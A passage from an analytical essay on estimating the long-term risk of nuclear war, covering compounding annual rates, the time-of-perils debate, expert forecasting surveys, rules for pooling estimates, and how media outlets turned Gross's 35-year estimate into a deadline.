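- fate draws each decade as a whole: 74%
- fate draws the whole century at once: 45%

In the last case, nine centuries out of ten are quiet throughout, and the tenth almost certainly ends in war.

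The Cuban missile crisis lasted about two weeks, so the first figure is nearly right for crises like that one. But how often such crises happen depends on rivalries and alliances that can last for decades. A forecaster who expects the present hostility between the nuclear powers to continue should treat at least part of the risk as persistent.

The Strategist describes a different kind of dependence, in which one dangerous year makes the next one safer. On this account, the risk in 1963 was lower because 1962 had been so dangerous, so comparing years to independent coin flips is misleading. The history is plausible, but the pattern does not by itself mean that the risk over a century is lower. If exactly one year in every decade is a crisis year, the century risk in the example rises slightly, to 88%, because no century can have unusually few crises.

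Learning from a crisis reduces the century risk only if it lowers the average annual risk. If fear kept the annual risk at 0.1% for five years after each crisis, the century risk would still be 86%, because nearly all the danger is in the crisis years. If fear instead made crises half as frequent, the century risk would be 73%.

### A dangerous period that might end

Many people who worry about existential catastrophe think the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves "in a flash". Some learn to limit its use and pass safely through what he called the time of perils, and the others perish. Derek Parfit had the related idea that we live at the hinge of history, an especially influential time. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk by 2100 at 1 in 6 and compares humanity to a child that has grown strong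 before growing wise.

The usual argument for making existential risk a top priority starts from a high present risk and a vast possible future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these two work against each other. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

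v(1 − r) / r

This is four centuries' worth if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. Now suppose that someone can reduce the risk by a fraction f, but only for this century. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything expected after it. The reduction is therefore worth f × v, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect afterward. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%.

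If the action removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, it is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one point off is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%. Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow, and lets the action lower the risk in every future century. Even cutting the risk in every century by a tenth is worth only five ninths of v if r is 20%.

The result changes if the risk later falls sharply. With a risk of 20% a century for N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth:

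| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Spending heavily to survive a dangerous period makes sense only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people with a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces this risk for only a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life probably follows. Someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

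None of this weakens the case for preventing nuclear war to protect people alive now, who are Gross's main concern. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the benefit to the present generation alone.

### Whether the danger will fall

People who expect the danger to fall have three main reasons, and Thorstad finds none of them sufficient.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so even perfect unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most 20. The importance of reducing the risk would rise by no more than that factor. This argument seems incomplete for nuclear war, because a united world would also have no rival states to fight one. The better objection is that nobody has explained how humanity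 would become united.

In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they shift resources to safety and the risk eventually heads towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology drives the largest risks more than consumption does, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would prefer that others pay. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant suggests that the model's conclusion mostly comes from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast.

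Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century. Engineered diseases and hostile AI systems could probably reach people on Mars too.

Thorstad leaves aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

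*Extinction risk and longtermism* responds to Thorstad by applying Weitzman's reasoning to extinction rates. The lower of two possible rates dominates in the long run, which makes reducing risk more valuable. Whether this works depends on how the action reduces risk. If it takes one percentage point off this century's risk, someone who thinks 20% and 2% are equally likely should value it at 0.275v, three times its value at the average rate of 11%. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth 0.1v at either rate, so the uncertainty makes no difference. The same critique notes that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so Gross's 2% a year doesn't belong in Thorstad's formula.

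*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that even a tiny constant risk adds up. At 0.001% per thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 22,000. But the paper argues that we should assign a fair probability to reaching a state in which extinction risk is close to zero. This is a stronger objection, because an average over possible futures can depend on an unlikely one. If there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, that possibility alone adds 1.6v to the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, 16 times the value in the simplest model. Showing that the drop is unproven or even improbable is therefore not enough to dismiss the objection.

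However, the 1% chance also needs evidence, and the answer depends heavily on the later risk. If that risk is one in a million per century instead of 0.01%, the same 1% chance adds 160v. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these two risk levels.

### A rate that rises in 2037

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) models the start of a dangerous period for engineered pandemics. He asks whether faster scientific progress is still good if it also brings forward the day when small groups can design deadly viruses. In his model, the annual risk is low until that day, then rises to a higher, constant level.

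Clancy derives both values from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The specialists' median estimates were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. He converts these medians in three steps.

1. He removes the effect of other upheavals. A specialist might give a low figure for 2100 only because AI could have transformed the world, or humanity could have died out, by then. If civilisation continues much as it is, the three estimates become 1.26%, 9.06% and 14.62%.

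2. He spreads the 2030 figure evenly over the seven years from 2023, which gives 0.18% a year for the period before the danger rises.

3. He picks a starting year, 2037, and solves for the higher rate that brings the total by 2050 to 9.06%. The answer is 0.53% a year.

For the superforecasters, with a start in 2038, the rate rises from 0.04% to 0.08%.

The forecasts fix only the accumulated rate up to 2050, so the later the dangerous period starts, the higher its annual rate must be. The rate is 0.41% a year if the period starts in 2030 and 1.1% if it starts in 2045. Clancy chooses a year in the range where the result isn't very sensitive to the choice. He also regards the evidence for a dangerous period as weak, because the changes in the rate are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and only 14 of the forecasters were biosecurity specialists.

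In his model, the dangerous period lasts as long as civilisation continues in its present form, but the specialists' forecasts imply that they expected the rate to drop after 2050, to about 0.13% a year. Keeping the rate at 0.53% until 2100 gives a cumulative risk of 30%, about twice the 14.62% he derived from their answers. This has little effect on his comparison, because he is asking what happens if the danger starts a year later, and most of the distant risk is the same in both cases, but it would be a serious mistake to use the same model to estimate the risk over a century.

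### When people respond to the warning

In an interview with Scientific American, Gross compares nuclear war to the decay of an atom. He later says that the danger "isn't a force of nature that we have no control over", because people build, control and maintain the weapons. This is a good objection to his own comparison, since governments can react to a warning, while an atom decays at the same rate whatever physicists say about it.

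Gross credits mass protests against radioactive fallout with helping to bring about a ban on nuclear tests. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark writes that, by Reagan's and Gorbachev's accounts, research on nuclear winter was a major reason for the deep cuts they began in the 1980s. He pictures the world's arsenals as a machine with two knobs, one for explosive power and one for the annual chance that it goes off. Cutting warheads turns down the first knob and may or may not turn down the second. A treaty could therefore make a nuclear war much less likely to be existential while leaving the annual probability of war at 2%.

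A century figure is thus conditional on what governments do. To get an unconditional one, a forecaster has to weigh the possible responses:

P(war) = P(war | response) × P(response) + P(war | no response) × P(no response)

Gross's 35-year figure assumes that the annual risk stays at 2%. If governments took ten years to cut it to his target of 0.1%, and it stayed at 2% until then, the risk over a century would be 25%. If they did nothing, it would be 86%. Someone who thinks these two outcomes are equally likely should estimate the century risk at 56%. The first ten years account for 18 of the 25 percentage points, and if the cut took 30 years instead, the century risk would be 49%.

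Two forecasters can agree about the present danger and still publish very different figures if one assumes that policy stays as it is and the other allows for a response.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to test, because a successful warning removes most of the evidence that could show whether it was needed. If governments act on Gross's warning and 35 years pass without a nuclear war, he may have been right, since he never said what would happen if they acted, or the true rate may have been 0.2% all along, making the warning unnecessary. Suppose a rival puts the rate at 0.2% whatever governments do. If nothing changes, 35 years without a nuclear war have a 50% chance on Gross's view and a 93% chance on the rival's, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in the rival's favour. If governments adopt measures after five years that Gross expects to lower the rate to 0.1%, the chances are 88% and 93%,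 and the ratio is only 1.06.

A vague condition like Snow's or Gross's makes this worse, because someone defending the forecast can always point to some treaty or summit. Forecasters can limit the problem by stating in advance which measures would count and how far each would lower the rate. Gross points to the list of steps in the declaration he helped bring about, which is a start, but he doesn't say how many of them it would take to lower the rate from 2% to 0.1%.

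## Combining the estimates of many experts

Any projection of the risk of nuclear war has to start from somebody's estimate of the rate, whether that rate rises, falls or stays constant. One person's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Combining many people's estimates helps if their errors differ and cancel out, but it doesn't remove the errors they share.

### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

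*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts so far, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years, which the report calls a *nuclear catastrophe*.

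The researchers found experts through professional networks, staff pages and the author lists of reports, and asked people to nominate two colleagues who shared their views on nuclear risk and two who didn't. An expert needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 171 experts who volunteered and qualified, 110 completed the first round of questions. A separate group of 41 superforecasters also completed it. Participants received $525 on average, and the median participant spent nine hours on the two rounds. A sample of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

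The annual rates in the table assume a constant rate over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045.

| Group | Median by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual rate | Middle half as annual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% | 0.05–0.97% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007–0.11% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% | 0.05–2.0% |

Gross's 2% a year would give a 35% chance over the same period. Three quarters of the experts gave 18.5% or less, so his estimate would be well above most of theirs and level with those of the most worried quarter of the public. The experts who gave high estimates cited much the same reasons as he does, including tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited the long time nuclear weapons have gone unused, the deterrent effect of mutual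 destruction, and the number of cities a war would have to hit to kill 10 million people.

The experts disagreed widely. Their answers had a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the superforecasters. A few very high answers also pull the experts' average above their median. The quartiles alone imply that the average is at least 6.1%, because a quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more and another quarter gave between 5% and 18.5%.

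Williams and colleagues also asked how likely a nuclear launch on a false alarm is before 2030. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree models the same event. The median expert gave 1.3%, or about 0.23% a year, while the model's median is 0.9% a year for the United States and Russia alone. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, which is equivalent to an annual rate about a fiftieth of the model's. Nobody knows which estimate is right, but the experts probably don't share the model's assumption that a leader who receives a false alarm in calm times has a one-in-three chance of launching.

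The median expert put the chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. If the overall risk is 5%, it would be 11.5% with an invasion and 2.8% without one. More than half of the overall risk would then come from scenarios in which China invades. This calculation is rough because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other.

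The experts were less hopeful than Gross about how far policy could lower the risk. The six policies in the survey included a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and a review by each state of its safeguards against mistaken launches. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. Gross hopes to reduce the annual risk from his estimate of 2% to 0.1%, a factor of 20.

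### Where 2% stands among earlier surveys

Williams and colleagues convert the results of earlier surveys to annual rates, which the table shows together with their own.

| Year | Event | Respondents | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 specialists | 29% | 0.68% |
| 1997 | The same | 23 generalists | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
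| 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 50 security experts | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2% or 0.45% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

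The 2015 entry, a survey by the think tank Project for Study of the 21st Century, has two values because Williams and colleagues report it in two ways. Their text gives a median of 5% over 25 years, or 0.2% a year. Their table gives 6.8% by 2030 and an annual rate of 0.45%, which fits a period of about 15 years. Because the two annual rates differ by more than a factor of two, the original survey is worth checking before using either.

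Only the 2005 survey by Senator Lugar's office has a rate as high as Gross's, and it covered a much broader event than most of the others. The estimated rates are generally lower for events that kill more people, as they should be. A rate of 2% a year for any nuclear attack is compatible with the experts' 0.24% for a nuclear catastrophe if about one attack in eight kills more than 10 million people.

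The superforecasters' rates are harder to reconcile. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times the threshold in the 2024 survey, yet superforecasters gave about the same annual rate for both thresholds. Different people answered in different years, and the 2022 group answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even so, 0.05% a year is evidently an imprecise estimate for either threshold.

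### The tournament of 2022

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also supplied the pandemic forecasts that Clancy used. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on nuclear weapons, AI, biology and existential risk in general. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of superforecasters or groups of experts. Later they tried to persuade members of the other group. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written arguments.

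A catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. These are the final medians for 2100, with the AI figures as Hadshar reports them in an account written with the institute:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
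| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of 20% from experts and 9% from superforecasters for a catastrophe from any cause. For extinction, the medians are 6% from experts and 1% from superforecasters.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for nuclear catastrophe than for nuclear extinction. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a nuclear catastrophe of this size ends in extinction, which is 7% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. Participants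 also disagreed about whether to count 1945 and how to treat near misses. One team noted that the choice of historical record could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The tournament also had a question about a much smaller event, a single nuclear explosion that kills more than 1,000 people. Superforecasters gave it a 4% chance by 2030, and nuclear experts, only four of whom answered, gave it 4.5%. These estimates work out to 0.5–0.6% a year. Even though this event is close to the broadest reading of "nuclear war", these annual rates are about a quarter of Gross's.

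The medians for three dates show how people expected the danger to change over time. The table gives the annual rate of catastrophe that each group's medians imply for each period.

| | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, experts | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| AI, experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

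The nuclear medians imply a nearly constant rate. Williams and colleagues put the annual rate from 2022 to each of the three dates at 0.11–0.12% for the experts and 0.05–0.06% for the superforecasters. Uncertainty about the rate should make the long-run figure lower than a constant rate implies, but only slightly at rates this low. So either the forecasters expected nuclear danger to stay about the same all century, or they chose one rate and extrapolated it. For AI, both groups expected the danger to be much greater after 2030, presumably because they thought sufficiently powerful systems would take that long to arrive.

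### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion, although each had an incentive to share its best arguments. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence as Bayes's theorem requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. The people most worried about AI fit this description. Their forecasts were extreme for the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated how worried others were.

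Participants offered more ordinary reasons in the online discussion of the institute's announcement. One said he needed about 90 minutes for a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Others missed live conversation, since the teams argued in written comments. These complaints are believable, but it is unclear whether a better format would have brought the two sides together. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from a general sense of how dangerous the world is, which arguments about any one risk wouldn't easily change.

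### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 short-range questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

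| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the experts by a ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1. The four results are far from independent, because the same general progress in AI produced all of them. Together they are not much stronger evidence than a single result, whereas four independent results would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1. They also concern how fast AI improves, so someone could have foreseen all four and still be wrong about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

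The superforecasters' error has a precedent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin. In the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters remained too cautious.

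By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than the educated members of the public, but individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

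The people who were most accurate in the short run didn't agree about the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so we can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the experts' 8% for nuclear catastrophe and the superforecasters' 4%.

### Rules for pooling

A pooling rule combines a group's answers into a single figure. The *mean* adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The *median* is the middle answer. The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.

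Six members of Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Their estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The mean is 17.3% and the median is 13%, while Samotsvety reports the geometric mean of odds, 9.7%. For an alien invasion, three members' estimates ranged from 0.00000025% to 0.1%. The group's pooled figure is 0.00014%, and the mean is about 240 times higher.

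Each rule has something in its favour:

- The mean is correct if exactly one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. Its weakness is that a single high answer can dominate it, so it hardly distinguishes between a colleague who says 0.1% and one who says 0.0001%.

- The median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. Williams and colleagues chose it for that reason and because it is simple. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy on the short-range questions by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. Even so, it did not beat simply extending the trend.

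- The geometric mean of odds responds consistently to new evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies everybody's odds by 3, and so multiplies the pooled odds by 3 as well. On past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it scored better than the mean or the median of the same forecasts. But one answer of 0% reduces the whole group's figure to zero.

The accuracy results come from questions whose answers people could check within a few years, so they provide little evidence about which rule works best for annual rates between 0.05% and 5%.

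Over a long period, the combined estimate also depends on whether one pools the rates or the risks. If five experts give hazard rates of 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 5% a year, the corresponding risks over a century are 4.9%, 18%, 39%, 63% and 99.3%.

| Method | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of the rates, then compound | 4.7% | 38% |
| Take the median | 4.9% | 39% |
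| Average the five risks | 11.2% | 45% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds of the five risks | 4.9% | 53% |
| Average the rates, then compound | 12.6% | 74% |

The same five opinions can therefore give a century risk of 38% or 74%. The last method gives a plug-in figure, which overstates the long-run risk. Averaging the risks avoids this, and is the best choice when the experts are describing a lasting rate and there is no reason to trust any of them more than the others.

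The geometric mean of odds gives a ten-year risk equivalent to 0.5% a year and a century risk equivalent to 0.76% a year, so the group appears to expect growing danger even though every member assumed a constant rate. This happens because odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 100%. The fifth expert's estimate of 5% a year gives a century risk of 99.3%, or odds of 147 to 1. An estimate of 10% a year would have raised that expert's century risk only to 99.995%, but it would have raised the pooled figure from 53% to 76%. The average of the experts' risks would have stayed at 45%.

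A drawback of averaging the risks is that, over short periods, the result can depend mostly on one expert. The fifth expert alone accounts for 70% of the ten-year average of 11.2%.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge advises against combining estimates without carefully checking how they might interact, because people made them with different methods and evidence and for different purposes. Averaging Gross's 2% with the 2024 experts' 0.24% would ignore this advice, since Gross and the experts may have been estimating different events.

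### What pooling can't repair

Experts on nuclear war read the same histories of the Cuban missile crisis and know each other's published figures, so their errors are probably correlated. If every pair of experts has errors with a correlation of r, a group of n is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With r at 0.5, the 110 experts of 2024 are worth about two independent ones. Even with r at 0.1 they are worth only nine. Nobody has measured r for nuclear war, and doing so would take many outcomes.

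The wording of a question can also push everybody's answers in the same direction. In the discussion of the tournament, a reader pointed to an experiment in which members of the public gave risks of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that he or she expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If the percentage format led everyone to answer ten times too high, every pooling rule would give a figure about ten times too high.

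People also choose whether to take part. The organisers posted a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such risks seriously.

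Most of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues worked in universities and think tanks, and very few came from Russia, China or the Koreas, partly because the survey was only in English. Experts affiliated with governments tended to give lower estimates and those in advocacy organisations higher ones, but these groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. A larger sample from the same networks would reduce the statistical error but would not correct the imbalance in who was surveyed.

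Above all, forecasters of nuclear war get no feedback that could correct the errors they share.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose *reciprocal scoring* as a partial substitute for the missing outcomes. They would randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. A team could then learn within days how well it had predicted the other's 25-year forecast of an engineered pandemic.

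Suppose you expect the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly. Your best guess at its median is then your own best estimate of the truth, since the other team is also trying to estimate the truth. If everyone reasons this way, nobody can gain by answering differently, which makes honest effort an *equilibrium* in game theory. Another equilibrium is for everyone to say 5% because it is a round number, which gives everyone a perfect score without having thought about the question. Karger and his co-authors want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call the method a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it also predicts real outcomes.

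Some evidence suggests that it does so over short periods. Over long periods, even good rules can't remove the main weakness, which is that two teams with the same mistaken belief will predict each other very well. If both start from Perry's 1%, both will score highly whether the true rate is 0.1% or 3%.

In the 2022 tournament, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, but Hadshar warns that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

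The 2024 results are even harder to use, because giving more weight to experts who predicted their colleagues' answers well could raise or lower the estimate, depending on which predictions one scored. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the expert median for nuclear catastrophe gave a median risk of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third and 0.5% for the middle third. Part of this gap is almost automatic, because an expert who believes the risk is 25% and assumes that colleagues agree will miss a median of 5% by a long way. On the questions about events before 2030, by contrast, experts who predicted their colleagues well generally gave higher risks of catastrophe.

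## How to report a long-term risk and its uncertainty

Readers can use even a good estimate only if they know what it measures and how uncertain it is. Gross called his figure crude, but much of the press coverage repeated the 35 years without that warning.

### From a median to a deadline

If the annual risk is 2%, there is an even chance of avoiding nuclear war until about 2060. Within days of Gross's interview with Ghose, the British entertainment site LADbible presented this as a deadline. Seddon (2026), in *Nobel Peace Prize winner has chilling warning for when humanity will end*, wrote that it's unlikely any of us will survive past 2060. The article's quotation of Gross begins just after he calls the estimate crude. The headline also calls him a Peace Prize winner, though his Nobel Prize is in Physics. This error matters more than most because a Peace Prize suggests expertise in war.

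Slashdot's headline, *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, overstates Gross's estimate. At a 2% annual risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 36%, and the chance that humankind survives is higher still. Slashdot's quotation also omits the start of Gross's sentence, "I feel it's not a rigorous estimate".

Similar changes happened in other languages. The Greek headline of Newsit's *Νομπελίστας φυσικός προειδοποιεί* says, in quotation marks, that humanity has "just 35 years" to live, where Gross had said "about". The title of *Нобелевский лауреат считает, что человечество не проживет больше 50 лет* (2026), from the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, means "Nobel laureate believes humanity won't last more than 50 years". The channel's summary adds the climate crisis to the dangers he sees, although he told Scientific American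 that climate change by itself can't kill all of humanity.

Other outlets did better. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, kept both of Gross's warnings and added the condition "if current trends continue", which is roughly the constant-rate assumption his calculation needs. However, it changed the event from a nuclear war to an "existential catastrophe". In September, the Spanish edition of Gizmodo published *Un Nobel de Física hizo una cuenta sobre cuánto tiempo podría quedarle* (Parolari, 2026) and stated under the headline that Gross admits his calculation is not a scientific prediction.

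Gross is partly responsible for the deadline. He told Ghose "you have about 35 years" first and explained the estimate only when she asked. His caveats were in separate sentences, so an editor could cut them without leaving an obvious gap. Caveats are harder to cut from a sentence like "if the risk is 2% a year and stays there, there is an even chance of a nuclear war within 35 years", because the condition and the odds are part of the claim.

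### What changes when the format changes

Gross turned an annual risk into a lifetime because, he told Scientific American, 1% a year is "the sort of thing people shrug off". Psychologists have found that people react differently to the same risk when it is stated over a longer period.

*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) compared people's responses to the risk of driving when it was given per trip and when it was given over a lifetime. At the time, the chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years and some 40,000 trips, these come to about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. Fewer than 10% of the people who read the per-trip risks said the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of those who read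 the lifetime risks expected to use them more. Support for compulsory protection in cars was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. People who read the chance of a flood over a long period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read the one-year chance. (A 1% annual chance is 26% over 30 years.) In another experiment, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses also perceived more risk than a control group.

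These results show that the longer period makes people more concerned, but not that it makes them better informed. The drivers said only what they expected to do. People may overreact to "33%" or underreact to "1 in 100,000", so a fair report gives both figures.

The conversion is also less reliable for nuclear war than for driving. Accident rates come from millions of trips and change slowly enough for a lifetime figure to be meaningful. Converting Gross's 2% a year into 80% over a lifetime assumes that the rate stays the same until the 2100s. The lifetime figure is more persuasive than the annual one, but this assumption also makes it more speculative.

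Gross uses vivid images as well as the longer period. He recommended Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to the Scientific American interviewer, saying it would and should scare him. Such a scenario is a reasonable way to explain how bad a nuclear war would be. But it is equally frightening whether the annual risk is 0.2% or 2%, so readers can't use it to judge how likely the war is.

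The format also affects the numbers people give. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as being killed by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Either way, the public's 5% is weak evidence of what people believe, and anyone who reports such a figure should also report how the question was asked.

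Many experts leave out ranges because they fear the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and used figures such as the unemployment rate and the number of tigers in India. Some people saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some read in words that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The verbal warnings lowered trust somewhat, but the ranges hardly affected it.

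The figures in these experiments described the present, and their ranges were fairly narrow. Readers might react differently to a range of 2% to 51% for the risk of nuclear war over 35 years. Still, the results are a good reason to give a range instead of saying "this is only a crude estimate".

### Ranges and confidence ratings

The precision a report needs depends on how people will use it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three purposes. An insurer setting a price needs an accurate probability. A government deciding which of two dangers to tackle first may need to know only which is more likely. Organisations that want to work together may need only a lower bound they all accept.

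Someone who gives equal weight to annual rates of 0.2%, 1% and 4.8% for nuclear war could report that belief in several ways. Someone who won't weight the rates can use only the second and fourth ways.

| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Single probability | There is a 16.5% chance of nuclear war within ten years |
| Range of rates | The annual rate is between 0.2% and 4.8% |
| Full distribution | The annual rate is 0.2%, 1% or 4.8%, each with a chance of one in three |
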